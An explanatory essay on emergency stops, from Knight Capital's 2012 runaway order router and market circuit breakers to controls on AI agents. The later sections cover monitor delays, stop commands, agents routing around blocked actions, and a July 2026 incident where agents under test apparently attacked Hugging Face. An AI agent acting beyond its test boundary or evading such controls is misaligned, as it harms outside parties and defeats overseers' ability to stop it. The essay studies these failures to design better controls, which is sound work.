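Software can do a lot of damage without controlling a physical machine. In trading, operators often have much longer to intervene than a driver does, but losses grow while they work out what is wrong.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing program, SMARS, sent millions of unintended orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

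SMARS took a customer's order and split it into smaller ones, which it sent to exchanges. An old function in the software, Power Peg, had once done the same job, with a counter that told it to stop when it had bought or sold enough shares. Four steps turned this function into a hazard:

1. In 2003, Knight stopped using Power Peg but left the code on its servers.
2. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.
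3. In 2012, Knight's developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on.
4. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked.

When orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server, they started Power Peg. Power Peg had no working counter, so it kept sending orders after it had already filled what customers asked for. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

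Between about 8:01 am and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these warnings, because Knight hadn't designed the messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account, but they couldn't quickly tell where those positions came from because the account combined several sources. Their monitoring tool raised no alarms, didn't display the account's limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

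The technology team looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. The previous version contained the fault, so those servers began to send unwanted orders too. Going back to the previous version is a common first response to a faulty update, but the team, like the operators at Three Mile Island, made things worse by acting on a wrong diagnosis.

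Knight's losses grew the longer it took to intervene, averaging about $10 million a minute ($460 million over 45 minutes), whereas the earlier braking examples had a deadline for intervention. If the loss had built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have limited it to about $50 million. Staff could have disconnected it without knowing what Power Peg was. Stopping a system usually takes less understanding than repairing it, but Knight had given its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect.

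### Checks before an order leaves the firm

An automatic limit could have stopped the orders much sooner than any person. Knight's unwanted positions grew by an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, to about $6.65 billion. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, which SMARS would have passed in about a second at that rate. But Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

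The SEC had already told brokers to connect such limits. Its *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange. They must have controls reasonably designed to stop the following orders before they go out:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a preset credit or capital limit;
- orders with an implausible price or size, whether the problem shows in a single order or over a short period;
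- orders that look like duplicates.

Brokers must also review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

Where a trading system checks orders affects which errors it can catch. Knight had controls on orders before they reached SMARS, but not enough on the orders SMARS sent out. Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router sends ten orders for 100 each. If the router then fails to stop, a check on the customer's original order will find nothing wrong. A check on outgoing orders that compares the shares already bought with the customer's order would block the eleventh. The SEC listed this kind of comparison among the controls Knight lacked.

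Automatically blocking an order is a fixed emergency response, and it can be the wrong one. A firm that urgently needs to sell shares to reduce its risk could hit its own limit and stay exposed. Firms therefore have to set limits high enough for busy days, and someone has to be able to raise a limit quickly when there is a good reason.

The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's staff had reviewed their controls and concluded that they complied, but they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that those worked. They hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, test data left in another system cost Knight nearly $7.5 million, and the company fixed that particular problem. In its first enforcement action under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million, far less than its trading loss.

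### The trading halts of 24 August 2015

Exchanges use halts to give people time to think, which is an unusual purpose for a fixed emergency response. After a sudden crash in May 2010, US exchanges introduced a system called *limit up-limit down*. Software calculates a band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody can trade outside that band. If the price stays at the edge of the band, trading in the stock pauses for at least five minutes. The exchange that lists the stock then reopens trading, normally with an auction.

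Share prices fell sharply on the morning of 24 August 2015. According to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015), the most heavily traded fund that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies was down more than 5% before regular trading began. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts that day, 1,058 of them in just 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like ordinary stocks. ICI, which represents the fund industry, says some halts came within a minute of trading starting or resuming.

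The rules for reopening help explain the repeated halts. NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many of these funds, limited how far the price in a reopening auction could be from the last price. For a fund that had last traded above $50, the limit was 1%. Suppose panic selling has pushed a fund down to $60, although the stocks it holds are worth $72 a share. The auction can't set a price above $60.60. Buyers would pay more, so when trading resumes the price jumps to the top of its new band and stays there, which causes another halt.

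This example fits what happened fairly well. Nadig (2015), in *Key Findings on the SEC's August 24 Data Dump*, notes that 60% of that day's halts came while prices were rising from their lows. SEC staff found that the narrow limits slowed the recovery and may have caused more delays, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. The limits probably didn't start the trouble, though. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attribute the funds' halts to a surge in trading when fewer firms than usual were offering to take the other side.

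NYSE Arca agreed that its limits were too narrow. In the Federal Register notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2015), it proposed raising the 1% limit to 3% while it studied the problem. In the example, that would allow a reopening price of $61.80, still more than $10 too low.

Other exchanges used to be able to resume trading a halted stock after ten minutes, even if the listing exchange hadn't reopened it. The amendment in the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (2017) makes them wait for the listing exchange to reopen the stock, unless that exchange has a technical problem, and bars anyone from trading until there is a new price band. The exchanges expected this to reduce repeated halts.

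The market-wide trading halt had the opposite fault and never started. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 would have paused all US share trading for 15 minutes. The official index fell only 5.2%, while the fund that tracks it fell 7.8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reposts part of the SEC staff's report, attributes the gap to old prices in the index. The index uses prices from each stock's listing exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 stocks, so the index still used Friday's closing prices for the rest.

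A 15-minute pause might have helped by giving the exchange time to open the missing stocks. But the fund reached its low by 9:35 and had climbed back past its opening price by 9:40, so the pause might instead have frozen the market near its lowest point.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced its own market-wide halt, or *circuit breaker*, at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if the CSI 300 index of large mainland companies rose or fell by 5%, and for the rest of the day if it moved by 7%.

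The index hit both limits on the first trading day, Monday 4 January. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that the index took seven minutes after the first halt ended to reach the 7% loss limit. On Thursday it took even less time. According to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market's plunge* (2016), the first halt began at 9:42 and the market closed for the day at around 10:00, which leaves about three minutes of trading between the halt and the close. The authorities suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

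During the first halt, investors had 15 minutes to realise that another small fall would stop them from selling until the next day. Suppose an investor can sell immediately at a price 1% worse than they would get by waiting, but would lose 5% if the market closed before they sold. Selling immediately is better if the chance of a closure is above 20%. Each sale pushes the index closer to the limit, which raises that chance for everyone else. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which prices become more volatile as the market approaches a halt, which makes the halt more likely, and reports supporting evidence from market data.

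Researchers disagree about how much the magnet effect contributed to the slump in China. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery and increased volatility. The regulator, quoted in Reuters' *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016), said that the circuit breaker had done more harm than good but wasn't the main reason for the slump. Investors also had other worries. *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016), from the Bank of Finland's research institute BOFIT, points out that a six-month ban on share sales by major shareholders was about to end.

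The designers could have found part of the problem in old data. BOFIT notes that the same limits would have suspended trading 20 times in the previous summer. But replaying old prices wouldn't have revealed the rush to sell, because investors in 2015 had no circuit breaker to fear. Car developers rarely have this difficulty, since an object such as a plastic bag doesn't react when a car is about to brake. Designers of trading halts have to predict how investors will act once they know about the halts, and may learn little about a panic from a trial with a small group.

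### Emergency responses built into AI agents

An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running commands and reading the results. It may run thousands of commands while its user is away. Companies that develop these agents also use them on their own software, so an agent's mistake can affect the systems meant to control it.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examine this situation with methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries. They model a generic company based on documents published by developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI. The table lists responses they found in those documents or derived as requirements.

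| Response | What happens | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked action | The software refuses a command outside an approved list, or waits for a person to allow it | People approve without reading, or the agent finds another route |
| Automatic halt | The task stops when the agent goes beyond the conditions in which developers have validated it | The halt interrupts a job halfway |
| Fallback to another model | A weaker but more trusted model, or a person, takes over | A false alarm replaces good work with worse |
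| Slowing down | The software limits the agent's pace or holds its output until monitoring catches up | Useful work waits as well |

Like the market access rule, the first and last of these act before the agent's work takes effect. Much of the monitoring comes later, when reviewers can still learn a lot from the record but can't prevent anything in it. The developers' documents describe reviews after an agent has finished a session, and one delay that Carlucci and colleagues examine is 30 minutes. An agent that runs a command every two seconds would run 900 commands in that time.

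### When a stop command comes too early or too late

In the same analysis, an engineer or a safety team can send a command that ends a running copy of the agent. The command can arrive too late if the alert sits in a queue, the person who notices the problem needs someone else's approval, or staff have become used to false alarms.

Suppose an agent adds a faulty change to a company's software at 10:00. An automated process installs the change on other servers at 10:05, a monitor flags it at 10:30, and an operator stops the agent at 10:31. Stopping the agent does not remove the fault from the servers, and other programs that the agent started may keep running.

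Stopping a system too early can also do harm. If an agent is replacing a database by deleting the old version and then writing the new one, a stop command that arrives between the two steps leaves the company with neither. Developers can prevent this by making the two steps a single *transaction*, so that the software restores the old database if anything interrupts the change. An operator can then stop the agent safely without first having to find out what it is doing.

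Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to generate about 250 ways commands could fail, checked them, and had another copy of the model group them into broader types. They don't estimate how likely any of the failures is, and they had no data from inside a company. Their list is therefore a good source of tests but weak evidence about which failures are common.

### Nine days in July 2026

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, gives some idea of how far people can fall behind. It ran from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, OpenAI found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out during a test of their cybersecurity skills.

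These dates don't show how quickly anyone noticed that something was wrong. Finding out who is behind an attack usually takes longer than detecting it, and Hugging Face knew about this one at least four days before OpenAI recognised its own part. The gap still mattered for control, because OpenAI could have stopped the agents but didn't know what they were doing. Hugging Face could only defend its own systems, since it had no command that would stop somebody else's agents.

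Faster reactions at OpenAI would have helped only if someone there had received a signal. An automatic response at the boundary of the test environment could have cut the connection when an agent reached any system outside an approved list, without needing to identify an attack. Like the check at the exit of Knight's order router, this works only if the developers have found all the exits.

### What developers should settle in advance

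Singapore's government published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026. It recommends that organisations assess the risks before deploying an agent, limit what the agent can access and do by itself, and decide when a person must approve an action, for instance before the agent does something irreversible. It also recommends that developers test agents before deployment and monitor them afterwards, and that users get the information and training they need to use agents responsibly.

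The limits on access are probably the most dependable part, since they work even when nobody is watching. Approval is less reliable, because users may click "yes" out of habit, as Billings feared pilots would. Reserving approval for a few irreversible actions makes users more likely to read the request.

OpenAI's September 2026 proposal would apply safety cases, like those for automated vehicles, to the training of AI models. The Hugging Face attack took place during a test, so a safety case that covered only a model's public release would have come too late. For training, the company would have to show that its controls work while the model is still changing. An outsider could then ask, for example, how staff would stop every copy of an agent and when they last tried it.

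Someone also needs the authority to stop the system. Carlucci and colleagues found a named team in the published frameworks that could allow wider use of a model inside the company before a full audit, but no named team that could restrict that use. The frameworks mention the ability to pause a model but don't specify who decides. Companies may well have settled this privately. If they haven't, their staff could end up looking for the cause of a problem while the system keeps running, as Knight's staff did.

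### Where the comparison with vehicles fails

Developers can accept many more false alarms from a coding agent than from a car, because an agent that pauses by mistake usually delays its user by a few minutes, while a car that stops by mistake on a motorway may cause a crash. If only one automatic pause in 200 is justified, but that one prevents damage 1,000 times as bad as a needless pause, the pauses are well worth having. The same rate of false alarms would be intolerable for emergency braking. The case against human overrides is also weaker for these agents, since a nervous user who pauses one for no good reason does little harm.

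Pausing an agent even for a minute may be expensive if it runs a service other people depend on or is managing a firm's trades in a falling market. A company can also become so dependent on its agents that it no longer has a safe way to switch them off. Developers can check for this with a planned shutdown on a quiet day.

An agent's effects can also be harder to find and undo than a vehicle's. When a car has stopped, the people who arrive can usually see where it is and what it has hit. An agent's effects may be spread over many systems, and they remain after it is stopped. Carlucci and colleagues would have the company cancel any passwords or access keys the agent obtained, delete accounts it created and restore the settings it changed. Nobody can undo the disclosure of confidential data that the agent has already sent to someone else.

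Developers can avoid some of this work by holding an agent's changes in a queue until the monitor has checked them. If the monitor takes 30 minutes, each change arrives half an hour late. But if somebody stops the agent in that time, they can delete the queued changes before any other system uses them.
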